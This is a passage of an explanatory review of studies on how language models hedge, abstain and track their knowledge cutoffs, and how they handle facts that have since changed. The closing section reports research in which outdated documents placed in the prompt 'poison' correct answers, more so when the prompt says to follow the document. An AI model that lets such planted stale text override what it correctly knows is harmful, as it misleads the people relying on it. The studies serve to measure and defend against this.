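| Model D, "Does it exist?" | 90% | 60% |
| Model E, "Does it exist?" | 85% | 70% |
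| Model D, "What does it mean?" | 50% | 20% |
| Model E, "What does it mean?" | 45% | 30% |

The correlation across the four rows is 0.93, even though Model D is more cautious than Model E on invented things and less cautious on rare ones. It is high because both models abstain much less when asked for a meaning. The type of question made a large difference in PhantomBench, so it probably accounts for part of the 0.755. Calculating the correlation across the eight models separately for each type of question would test the ranking better, though eight is a small sample.

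Fan and colleagues don't test the ranking either, but one of their results suggests that thinking could change it. GPT-5.2 abstained more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure real items. If thinking changes abstention by different amounts for the two kinds of item, two models with similar rates could swap places in the ranking.

The invented items also differ in kind. Many names in PhantomBench, such as "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show", are made of familiar parts. A model might partly recognise such a name and so treat it more like a rare real name than it would a wholly unfamiliar one. This could help explain both the high correlation and Gemma 3's readiness to answer, but neither paper tests it.

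### Where the errors are

Hedging can therefore rise with obscurity and still leave the most errors among rare facts. The following numbers are invented to show how.

| 100 questions about | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Justified hedge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous things | 95 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Rare things | 25 | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Invented things | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The last column assumes that the model knows every answer it gets right and never abstains when it knows the answer. Abstention rises steadily down the table, but errors peak in the middle row, where the model has lost most of its knowledge but the share of questions it answers has fallen less.

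A test with only invented names would put this model's justified hedge rate at 80%, but its rate on rare facts is 53%. The test would also miss needless hedges, because there are no facts to know about invented things. Invented names are still useful for quick comparisons, such as whether a new prompt makes a model more cautious, because they need no answer key. Researchers need real small-town libraries with documented opening dates to estimate how often a model hedges when it doesn't know those dates.

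## Whether claims of knowledge stop where dated knowledge stops

Dates offer another way to test whether a model's confidence matches what it learned. A model has learned nothing about events after its training text ends, so it should stop claiming knowledge at about that point. This ought to be easier than recognising an obscure fact, because many questions contain a date, and a model could apply a rule such as "don't claim to know anything after September 2024" without any sense of what it learned about a particular event.

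### Three cutoff dates

A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of its training data. Its self-reported cutoff is the date it gives when asked. Its measured cutoff is the date after which its accuracy on dated facts falls towards chance. *LLMLagBench* compares the three for 35 models, though some developers state no date. The dates can agree, as they do for GPT-4o, or differ by years.

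| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

When a developer states no knowledge cutoff, researchers may give different dates. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, DeepSeek publishes no cutoff for its V3.2 model. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists December 2024 for an experimental version, while *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) lists October 2025.

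A model's self-reported cutoff probably comes from example responses in its later training, not from any check of what it knows. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this for the related question of what year it is. Before instruction tuning, a version of the open model OLMo 2 gave years that varied with the prompt and averaged 2016. After tuning, it always gave 2023, the most common year in the tuning data. If a model's example responses include text written by older chatbots, it could learn an older chatbot's cutoff. That might be why gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5.

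### How researchers measure a cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure cutoffs by testing the models themselves. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the version with the lowest perplexity is closest to what the model learned. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but it predicted the 2019 versions best.

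They found two causes in the training data. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers' methods for removing duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can survive alongside the new one.

van Adrichem and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 models and found that the perplexity method missed the stated cutoff by 2.71 years on average. They treat this as error, and their verb-tense method came within 0.85 years. But Cheng and colleagues were looking for departures from the stated date, so part of the 2.71 years may be a real lag in what the models learned.

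Measuring perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* needs only written answers. Its researchers used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024, and rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know, and a grading model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.

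The researchers then put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that divides them into stretches with different averages. The algorithm adds a division only where it improves the averages' fit to the scores by more than a fixed penalty. The dates between stretches are called changepoints, and the last large drop is the best candidate for the end of the model's knowledge.

Many models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The researchers suggest that a developer may train a model on a large body of text up to one date, then add a smaller selection of newer text.

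Eleven models from nine developers have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training phase in the same week. A change around that date in the questions, or in web text that all the companies used, would better explain the coincidence.

Refusals also lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions before February 2023 and 46.8% of those in the next stretch. If refusals scored 0, the questions it did answer averaged 1.25 / (1 − 0.287) = 1.75 in the first stretch and 0.93 / (1 − 0.468) = 1.75 in the second, so its answers were just as good. The first changepoint might therefore reflect more caution, refusals prompted by a fall in knowledge, or both. Distinguishing these would require making the model answer the questions it refused.

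Some models stop claiming knowledge when their knowledge of the news ends, while others keep answering most questions. Of the questions from after the last changepoint, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%, gpt-oss-120b 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%.

### Pairing each answer with a claim

A better test measures a model's knowledge and its claims separately, on the same facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* does this with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They include monthly figures such as inflation, unemployment and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The correct answer is the value published at the time, even if officials later revised it.

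Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, they work as follows:

- The value question asks what inflation was and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- The recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The model chooses one of the eight options.
- The prediction question asks the model to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an outcome it doesn't know.
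- The dated question is the same as the prediction question, but it first tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

We say that a model claims a fact if it picks an option containing "I know", and disclaims it if it picks one containing "I do not know".

The researchers score knowledge on 1,340 "controlled" facts, of which 1,007 are numerical and 333 are about interest rates. They drop numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer. They keep all the interest-rate facts, but the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of those months, so a model could score 78% by always choosing "unchanged". They therefore compute accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged rates and average the three, which reduces the score for always choosing "unchanged" to one third. Each numerical fact has four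 options, so random guessing would score (1,007 × 0.25 + 333 × 0.33) / 1,340, or about 0.27, overall.

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right on the value question. On the recall question, it claimed to know 38% of the full sample. Of the controlled facts it said it did not know, it got 61% right on the value question. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but chose the correct value, $55.51, as its guess.

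The 38-point gap between 76% and 38% is somewhat exaggerated because the percentages cover different sets of facts. The paper's breakdown of the controlled facts implies that GPT-5 claimed knowledge of about 45% of them, so the gap on the same facts is about 31 points.

### Where knowledge and claims end

The researchers define a model's measured cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 accuracy. If a model got 83% right in those years and chance is 27%, the midpoint is 55%. They also record the last quarter in which the model's rate of claiming knowledge stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

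| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5's claims of knowledge stop in the same quarter as its knowledge, and those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o continue for one more quarter. Llama's continue for seven more quarters. They end much closer to its stated cutoff than to the point where its answers become unreliable, as we'd expect if the claims depended partly on a learned date.

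### Right about the date, wrong about the facts

The results are different for single facts. The next table divides the controlled facts at each model's measured cutoff. Its last column applies the earlier correction for guessing to the disclaimed facts before the cutoff. For GPT-5, the corrected value is (0.75 − 0.27) / 0.73, or about 66%.

| Model | Disclaimed after cutoff | Disclaimed before cutoff | Right on facts disclaimed before cutoff | Estimated share of those it knew |
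|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 46% | 75% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 60% | 37% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 22% | 31% | 5% |

GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 facts dated after its measured cutoff, and got 33% of them right, not far above chance. It also disclaimed knowledge of nearly half of the facts dated before the cutoff, but could identify the correct value for three-quarters of those. It therefore recognised the period it knew nothing about almost perfectly, but often misjudged what it knew from earlier periods.

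By the hedge rates defined earlier, with the same correction for guessing, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of about 38% of the pre-cutoff facts it knew (needless hedges) and about 81% of those it didn't know (justified hedges). Adding facts from after the cutoff raises the justified hedge rate to about 90% and leaves the needless hedge rate almost unchanged. Part of a model's score on a test that mixes the two periods therefore comes from recognising dates, though it might seem to come from recognising individual gaps in its knowledge.

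GPT-5's claims of knowledge partly predicted which individual facts it would get right. Its accuracy was 95% on facts it claimed to know and 61% on those it disclaimed, a gap of 34 points. Among facts from the same period, the gap fell to 18 points. GPT-4o's gap fell from 49 points to 39, so its disclaimers were a better guide to individual facts than GPT-5's, even though it answered far fewer correctly. DeepSeek had the smallest gap within periods, at 8 points.

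Llama has the opposite problem to GPT-5. It claimed to know about 138 (22%) of the 629 facts from after its measured cutoff. It rarely disclaimed facts from before the cutoff, and its accuracy on those it did disclaim was close to chance. Its disclaimers are therefore much safer to believe than its claims to know.

The type of fact explains part of the mismatch. GPT-5 got 59% of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5%, and GPT-4o got 33% right and claimed to know none. On interest-rate decisions, both models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. The models may have disclaimed nearly all the share prices because they had learned that people don't usually remember exact ones. Llama, in contrast, claimed to know 53% of the monthly economic figures and got 32% right.

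### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

The dated question shows how easily a prompt can change these claims. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as of the previous month, the share of facts it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with hardly any change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

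The drop may come from following the instruction rather than from a mistake about what the model knows. On 31 May 2023 nobody knew the inflation figure for June, so a model that follows the instruction should choose "I do not know the outcome". It should also be less accurate, because it would have to forecast the figure, but its accuracy didn't fall. So a disclaimer given under such an instruction isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact. This matters for financial backtests, in which researchers have a model "predict" past prices to see how well it forecasts.

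Li and colleagues found a similar problem with 477 forecasting questions and nine models. They told each model to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have done no better on events before their cutoffs than on events after them, but it removed only 48% of that gap.

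Later questions might be harder, so they also compared two models on events from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the cutoff they list for DeepSeek-V3.2 and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on events after both cutoffs. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 events is therefore more likely to come from what it had learned than from the difficulty of the questions.

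The results in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) look more favourable. The paper tested three models by giving them an earlier cutoff and two possible answers to each question, one fitting the earlier cutoff and one fitting the model's real cutoff. On direct factual questions, such as who the US president was, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They did so only 19.2% of the time when they had to ignore the consequences of a later event. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

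These findings are compatible. A model asked for the president as of 2022 can switch to "Joe Biden" because it learned that answer too. Inflation in June 2023 has no older answer, so the model would have to ignore the figure it learned, which is much harder. Models that reason before answering did better on the questions about consequences (about 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 71% for DeepSeek-R1), perhaps because they could work out what someone would have expected at the time.

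### How far the FinDendro results hold

For some models, the boundaries depend on the thresholds. Lowering both thresholds from one-half to one-third moved the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek by at most one quarter, and Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters. But GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so its small gap at the one-half threshold is not enough to conclude that its claims stop promptly.

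Llama's seven-quarter gap is stable across thresholds but varies by subject. On the free-text news questions in *LLMLagBench*, the same model's last changepoint was in September 2023, more than two years after its knowledge of economic figures ended in FinDendro. It refused 96% of the news questions after that date, so for news it mostly stopped answering when its knowledge ran out. It may have learned few exact economic figures from the last two years of its training text, while still treating such figures as familiar.

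Part of this difference may come from the format. A refusal lowers the score in *LLMLagBench*, so the date at which a model starts refusing will tend to coincide with the date at which its knowledge appears to end. FinDendro avoids this because its value question has no option to refuse. But choosing from its options is also easier than answering unaided, since models can recognise some answers they can't recall.

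GPT-5's disclaimers are therefore more reasonable than they look. Someone who can pick the right share price from a list but couldn't have named it might sensibly say they don't know it. Recognition is enough to spoil a backtest, which is the paper's main concern, but people who ask a model for a share price don't usually supply four options. The researchers could settle whether GPT-5 can also recall the disclaimed values by asking for them in free text. If it produced most of them, the disclaimers would be unnecessary by this stricter standard too.

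GPT-5 may also have inferred some of the values. If it learned the inflation figures for May and July, it has a good chance of picking the right one for June. The control for repeated values removes only the simplest such strategy. After the cutoff, the model has no later month to use, so its accuracy there is a poor guide to how well it could guess values from before the cutoff.

The wording of the question also affects how many facts a model claims to know. Llama claimed to know 48% of the facts on the recall question and 63% on the prediction question, while GPT-4o claimed to know 20% and 33%. The recall question told the models to choose "I do not know" if they didn't know. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they can't say how often a model would repeat the same claim.

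All four models are also fairly old, with no measured knowledge after the third quarter of 2024. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested newer models by asking each one 20 times for the market outcome of a given month, with only the date as a clue. A model's measured cutoff is the latest month whose outcome it recalls in more than 10% of its responses. This was June 2025 for GPT-5.5, six months before the date its developer gives, and October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5, three months before its developer's date.

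For Llama 3.1 70B, Jia found a cutoff of December 2023, which matches the stated date. *LLMLagBench* gives this model the same changepoints as Llama 3.3, so the later date probably reflects the method. Jia's cutoff depends on how often a model offers an outcome, and he checks accuracy only over the earlier period as a whole. The cutoff therefore partly measures where a model's claims end, and it can't show whether newer models still disclaim facts they can identify.

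### Numerical confidence about later events

FinDendro allows only "I know" or "I do not know". Nel instead asked for numerical confidence, using questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real events. His benchmark, KalshiBench, has 1,531 yes-or-no questions. He tested five models on 300 of them, all settled after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff he lists for any of the models. The answer was "yes" to 40% of the 300, so a model could get 60% right by always answering "no".

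Each model had to answer yes or no and give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt also included an instruction to be calibrated. Nel reports calibration errors from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But his detailed results suggest that most of the models used the scale incorrectly.

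| Model | Right | Average confidence in the likelier outcome | Reported calibration error | "No" answers | Times it put "yes" below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 12.0 points | 191 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 29.8 points | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 29.7 points | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 39.5 points | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 28.4 points | 204 | 42 |

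The prompt asked for the chance that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer. By "no, 95" it meant a 95% chance of "no", but the scoring treated this as a 95% chance of "yes". Only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly used the scale as the prompt asked, so the large differences in calibration error mostly reflect which models followed the format.

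The models were still overconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1%, but it was right 65.3% of the time, a gap of about 15 points. When its confidence was above 90%, it was wrong 27.7% of the time. Claude's average gap was under 5 points, but it was still wrong 20.8% of the time at that confidence level.

KalshiBench has no option to say "I don't know", and a forecast isn't a claim to know the outcome, so these results don't contradict GPT-5's perfect record of disclaiming later facts. GPT-5.2 is also a different model from GPT-5. But the results suggest that even a model that can tell when an event lies beyond its cutoff may report far too much confidence when asked how sure it is.

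## Why confidence does not show that a fact has changed

Someone who trusts a confident answer also assumes that what the model learned is still true, but the model's confidence can't show whether it is. If someone asks the model who the prime minister of Ruritania is, using the same words in January and December, it computes the same probabilities both times, even if Josef Marek replaced Anna Sapt in March.

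A warning that a fact may have changed has to be based on something other than the model's confidence, such as how often that kind of fact changes, how long ago the training text ended, or a newer source.

### How fast answers expire

Suppose that the holder of an office is equally likely to leave in any given month, however long they have already served. If holders stay for *m* years on average, the chance that the person in office at the cutoff is still there *t* years later is

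exp(−*t* / *m*).

For a prime minister, with an average tenure of four years, the chance of still being in office after 18 months is exp(−1.5 / 4) = 0.69. For a football coach, with an average tenure of 18 months, the chance of still being in the job is exp(−1.5 / 1.5) = 0.37. After 18 months, a model that remembered every name perfectly would still be wrong about nearly a third of the prime ministers and nearly two-thirds of the coaches.

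We can allow for imperfect memory by multiplying this chance by the chance that the model learned the right answer. The figures for what it learned are invented.

| Fact, 18 months after the cutoff | Learned correctly | Still true | Right today | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for gold | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | No hedge |
| Prime minister of Ruritania | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.68 | "As of my last update" |
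| Coach of a famous football club | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 | The last known name with its date |
| Opening of the Zenda library | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | "I may be wrong", or abstention |
| Coach of a minor football club | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.11 | Abstention |

A model that is well calibrated about its training text would be 99% confident in each of the first three answers. That confidence accurately reflects what the model learned, but only the answer about gold is 99% likely to be right today.

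The right hedge also depends on today's date. If we want at least a 90% chance that a perfectly remembered name is still correct, we can rely on the prime minister's for about five months after the cutoff and the coach's for about eight weeks. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model without the date tends to treat a year close to its cutoff as the current one, which would leave little time for either name to change. If the model's knowledge of the news ended six months before its stated cutoff, the chance that the prime minister's name is still correct falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

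A constant rate is only a rough guide, since many offices change hands on a schedule. A US president who took office in January 2025 will probably still be in office in 2028, but one near the end of a second term will leave on a known day. A model can learn these schedules from its training text, but it needs today's date to apply them.

### How confident models are in outdated answers

Elbadry and colleagues sorted models' wrong answers about office holders, coaches and owners into outdated ones, which they call "stale recall", and invented ones, or confabulations. They also measured the models' uncertainty using entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next piece of text and high when it spreads it over many. The average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations.

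A filter that flagged high-entropy answers missed 55% of the stale recalls, and 31% of the stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Confidence is therefore an unreliable way to catch stale recalls, though entropy does have some relation to staleness. If it had none, about half of the stale recalls would have been below that median.

These figures also don't quite describe the case of Anna Sapt. Elbadry and colleagues count an answer as stale recall only if the person had already left before the model's cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, though he had left before the cutoff. That answer was already wrong at the cutoff, so it's partly a failure to recall newer information. The same model named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania for 2024, but he was still in office at the cutoff, so his case belongs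 to a separate category. The model could well be more confident in names like his, because its most recent training text supported them, but the entropy figures don't cover that category.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues then looked for a signal of change in the models' activations. From their 1,342 facts, they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2026. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, they trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the start of the model's answer, whether the fact had "drifted", meaning that the correct holder for the year in question had taken over after the model's cutoff.

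The first version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 or higher, but it could do well just by using the year in the question, because only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a fact that has drifted. The researchers repeated the test using only those questions, and made sure that no fact appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUROC was then between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty or on signals of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance. One of these methods, which scored 0.54, compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, so it can't flag an outdated name that the model gives every time.

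The comparison probably makes the other methods look worse than they are. Across the whole dataset, between 46% and 76% of each model's responses were classed as wrong answers about facts that had not changed, and only 7% to 22% as correct answers about such facts. If the questions about later years had a similar mix, an uncertainty method would often have flagged wrong answers about unchanged facts, and the test would have counted these as false alarms. A score near chance therefore shows only that uncertainty doesn't separate changed facts from unchanged ones in this dataset. Uncertainty may still separate outdated answers from correct ones, and the entropy averages suggest that it partly does.

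The researchers trained another probe to distinguish stale recalls from confabulations, and it had an average AUROC of 0.96. A system could use this probe to choose a hedge, giving an outdated name with a date and withholding an invented one. However, it would need access to the model's activations, which people who use a model through a company's website don't have.

### What the probe could be reading

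Llama 2's training text ended before Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania, so its parameters cannot record that he did. Elbadry and colleagues describe drift as something the model encodes, but the probe must be using information that was available before the change, or information in the question.

It may rely on the kind of office. Suppose a test has 100 questions about football coaches and 100 about company owners, all about a date 3.6 years after the cutoff. If coaches last 18 months on average and owners 20 years, we'd expect about 91 of the coaches and 16 of the owners to have changed. A program that always ranked coaches as more likely to have changed than owners, using no other information, would have an AUROC of about 0.88. These tenures are invented, but the dataset mixes coaches and owners with heads of government and chairs of organisations. Even after the researchers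 removed the earlier years, the year in the question could still help, since an office is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024.

The probe could also pick up signs of a coming change. Pennsylvania limits governors to two consecutive terms, and Wolf was near the end of his second when Llama 2's training text ended. The model could have learned that he was about to leave without learning who would win the election.

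Some models may also have been trained on text from after their assumed cutoff. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, note that the developer of Qwen2.5 publishes no exact cutoff for it, while Elbadry and colleagues assign it June 2024. If that date is too early, some facts the model learned in training would be mislabelled as changes that happened too late for it to learn.

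Elbadry and colleagues ran two main checks on what the probe detects. In one, they compared stale recalls with answers that also named a former holder but concerned a fact that hadn't changed since the cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, but Sharp owned it that year. In all six models, the probe gave stale recalls positive scores on average and these other answers negative ones. So the probe does more than detect the names of former holders, but it could still be relying on the kind of office, if more of the stale recalls were about coaches and more of the other answers were about owners.

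The other check is the strongest evidence for their interpretation. They selected facts that changed between the cutoffs of two models and asked both models the same questions. Pennsylvania's governor, for instance, changed after Llama 2's cutoff and before Gemma 2's. If the probe detects what each model learned, the score should be high for Llama 2 and low for Gemma 2. Across 12 pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. Since the input was identical, the researchers conclude that it can't explain the difference.

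The two models had separate probes, each trained on labels that depended on its model's cutoff. The difference in labels alone could make the probes score the same question differently, so different scores don't show that the models learned different things.

A calculator that reads only the question and applies the formula for expiring answers could pass the test in place of the probes. If the question asks who holds an office in January 2026, and holders stay for four years on average, the chance of a change is about 56% for a cutoff in September 2022 and 33% for one in June 2024. The calculator gives the earlier cutoff a higher chance of a change on every question, so it would score 100% on the test without access to either model.

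Unless the researchers trained new probes for this check, the largest comparison probably also included some questions from the probes' training data. It used 985 questions, or 28% of the dataset, while each probe's training left out only about a fifth of the facts.

To settle this directly, researchers could train a classifier on the question text alone, with the same labels, and see whether the probe beats it. They could also train a probe on Llama 2's activations but label the facts as if the model's cutoff were June 2024. If that probe worked as well as the original, it would be hard to argue that the original was detecting when Llama 2's knowledge ended.

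Whatever the signal is, the models seem to make little use of it. Elbadry and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between stale recalls and correct answers about heads of government. Removing that component while the models answered changed none of the 300 answers tested in Llama 2. Amplifying it made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested. The researchers think the component reflects competition between several possible holders, not staleness itself. This would fit a model that has learned a list of names for an office and some indication that the latest holder may be replaced.

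The probe could be useful even if it mostly detects the kind of office and the year, since these are enough to justify a warning. But a program that reads only the question could then give much the same warnings, without access to the model's activations.

### Recognising questions whose answers change

Pletenev and colleagues built a program of this kind in 2025. They collected questions that people had asked an AI assistant, and linguists labelled each one "evergreen" if its answer stays the same or "mutable" if it changes. Most of the real questions were mutable, so the researchers generated another 1,449 evergreen ones. The resulting dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages.

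A small classifier trained on part of the question set and tested on the rest scored 0.91 on weighted F1, a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64. Twelve general-purpose language models also labelled the test questions after seeing ten examples. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, but two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than random guessing. So some models can recognise a changeable question quite well when asked to.

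The models' uncertainty was a much weaker guide to whether an answer might change than their labels were. On 400 questions, half of them evergreen, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the evergreen label was between 0.17 and 0.35. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the best models at labelling the questions, had a correlation of only about 0.2. It could mostly tell which answers might expire, but this had little effect on its confidence in its answers. That isn't necessarily a flaw in its confidence, but the wording of an answer needs to reflect whether it might expire. A developer could arrange this by having the model label the question before it responds.

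The evergreen label is a poor guide to whether the model learned the answer. Pletenev and colleagues tried to predict which questions from six older sets a small Llama model would get right. The label alone had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. Adding it to the usual measures of uncertainty raised the best AUROC by at most 0.03, and lowered it on one set. This may be partly because such sets contain few changeable questions and have old answer keys. But even with a perfect key, knowing that library opening dates don't change can't show whether the model learned when the library in Zenda opened.

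A label with only two values also puts the prime minister and the football coach in the same class, although the coach is much more likely to have been replaced. FreshQA separated fast-changing facts from slow-changing ones in 2023, but Pletenev and colleagues merged those classes when they used its questions to tune their classifier. Keeping them separate is better for choosing a hedge.

Models can also use a date as a reason to abstain, at least when it's far in the future. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models who would hold various positions on a date in 2050, and counted only "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o answered correctly 99% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 79%, and the older, smaller Llama 3 8B 2%. This test is easy, though, because nobody can know who will be president in 2050. To answer a question about today's president, a model has to judge whether its information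 is likely to be out of date.

### Chatbots that can search

A search tool can replace an old fact with a newer one. If a chatbot finds a page from last week that names the prime minister, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that the name is still right. But if the page is 18 months old, the chance is 69%, the same as for a model with a cutoff 18 months ago. A search tool therefore helps only if the chatbot uses it and the source is recent enough for the kind of fact.

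For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They judged the answers on five criteria, including timeliness, which covered whether the information was current and whether the chatbot recognised that its knowledge might be stale. Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

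TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes findings from a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok that began in mid-July. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, outdated or about something that hadn't happened yet.

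Some answers also varied from day to day. On some days, several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. On other days they said 2022. Someone who asked repeatedly could have noticed that something was wrong. A chatbot with search can vary more because it may find different pages or not search at all, while a model without search may give the same outdated answer every time, so repeating the question may not reveal the error.

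At least some of the errors came from chatbots that had current information. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had taken a total that ran to 1 August and subtracted the July arrivals, but not those on 1 August. A model can't have learned a three-day-old total in training, so the chatbot must have looked it up. We can't tell whether DeepSeek answered the question about Starmer without searching or found an old page.

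Full Fact's test had only 22 questions, so it can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes in general. But the problem isn't new or limited to one company. DIGIT reported that in an earlier BBC test, ChatGPT said Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office after both had left, and Microsoft's Copilot relied on out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence.

### When the source is out of date

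Outdated text in the prompt can make a model less accurate than no text at all. *EvolveBench* tests this as part of "awareness", its term for how a model responds to prompt text that doesn't fit the date of the question, not for awareness of gaps in the model's own memory. Zhu and colleagues asked models to name the holders of various positions at the end of 2024, and for some questions added a paragraph about a former holder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 55% to 39%. On average, the five models in this comparison lost 18% of their original score.

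Scores fell further in the reverse case, where the question was about an earlier date and the paragraph described the current holder. The models lost 48% of their score on average, and Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 48% to 10%. Dates in the paragraph helped somewhat. Without them, GPT-4o repeated the name in the paragraph on 40% of questions, up from 15%.

The paragraphs were artificial, since GPT-4o wrote them to describe one fact in detail. Ahmed and colleagues used real changes in official guidance. They collected 317 recommendations and rules from medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms that had once been correct but no longer were. For instance, US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

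Each model first answered the questions without a document. If it answered a question correctly, it was asked again with a short document stating the old rule, and the answer counted as "poisoned" if it was now wrong. On a set of medical questions, a neutrally labelled document poisoned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

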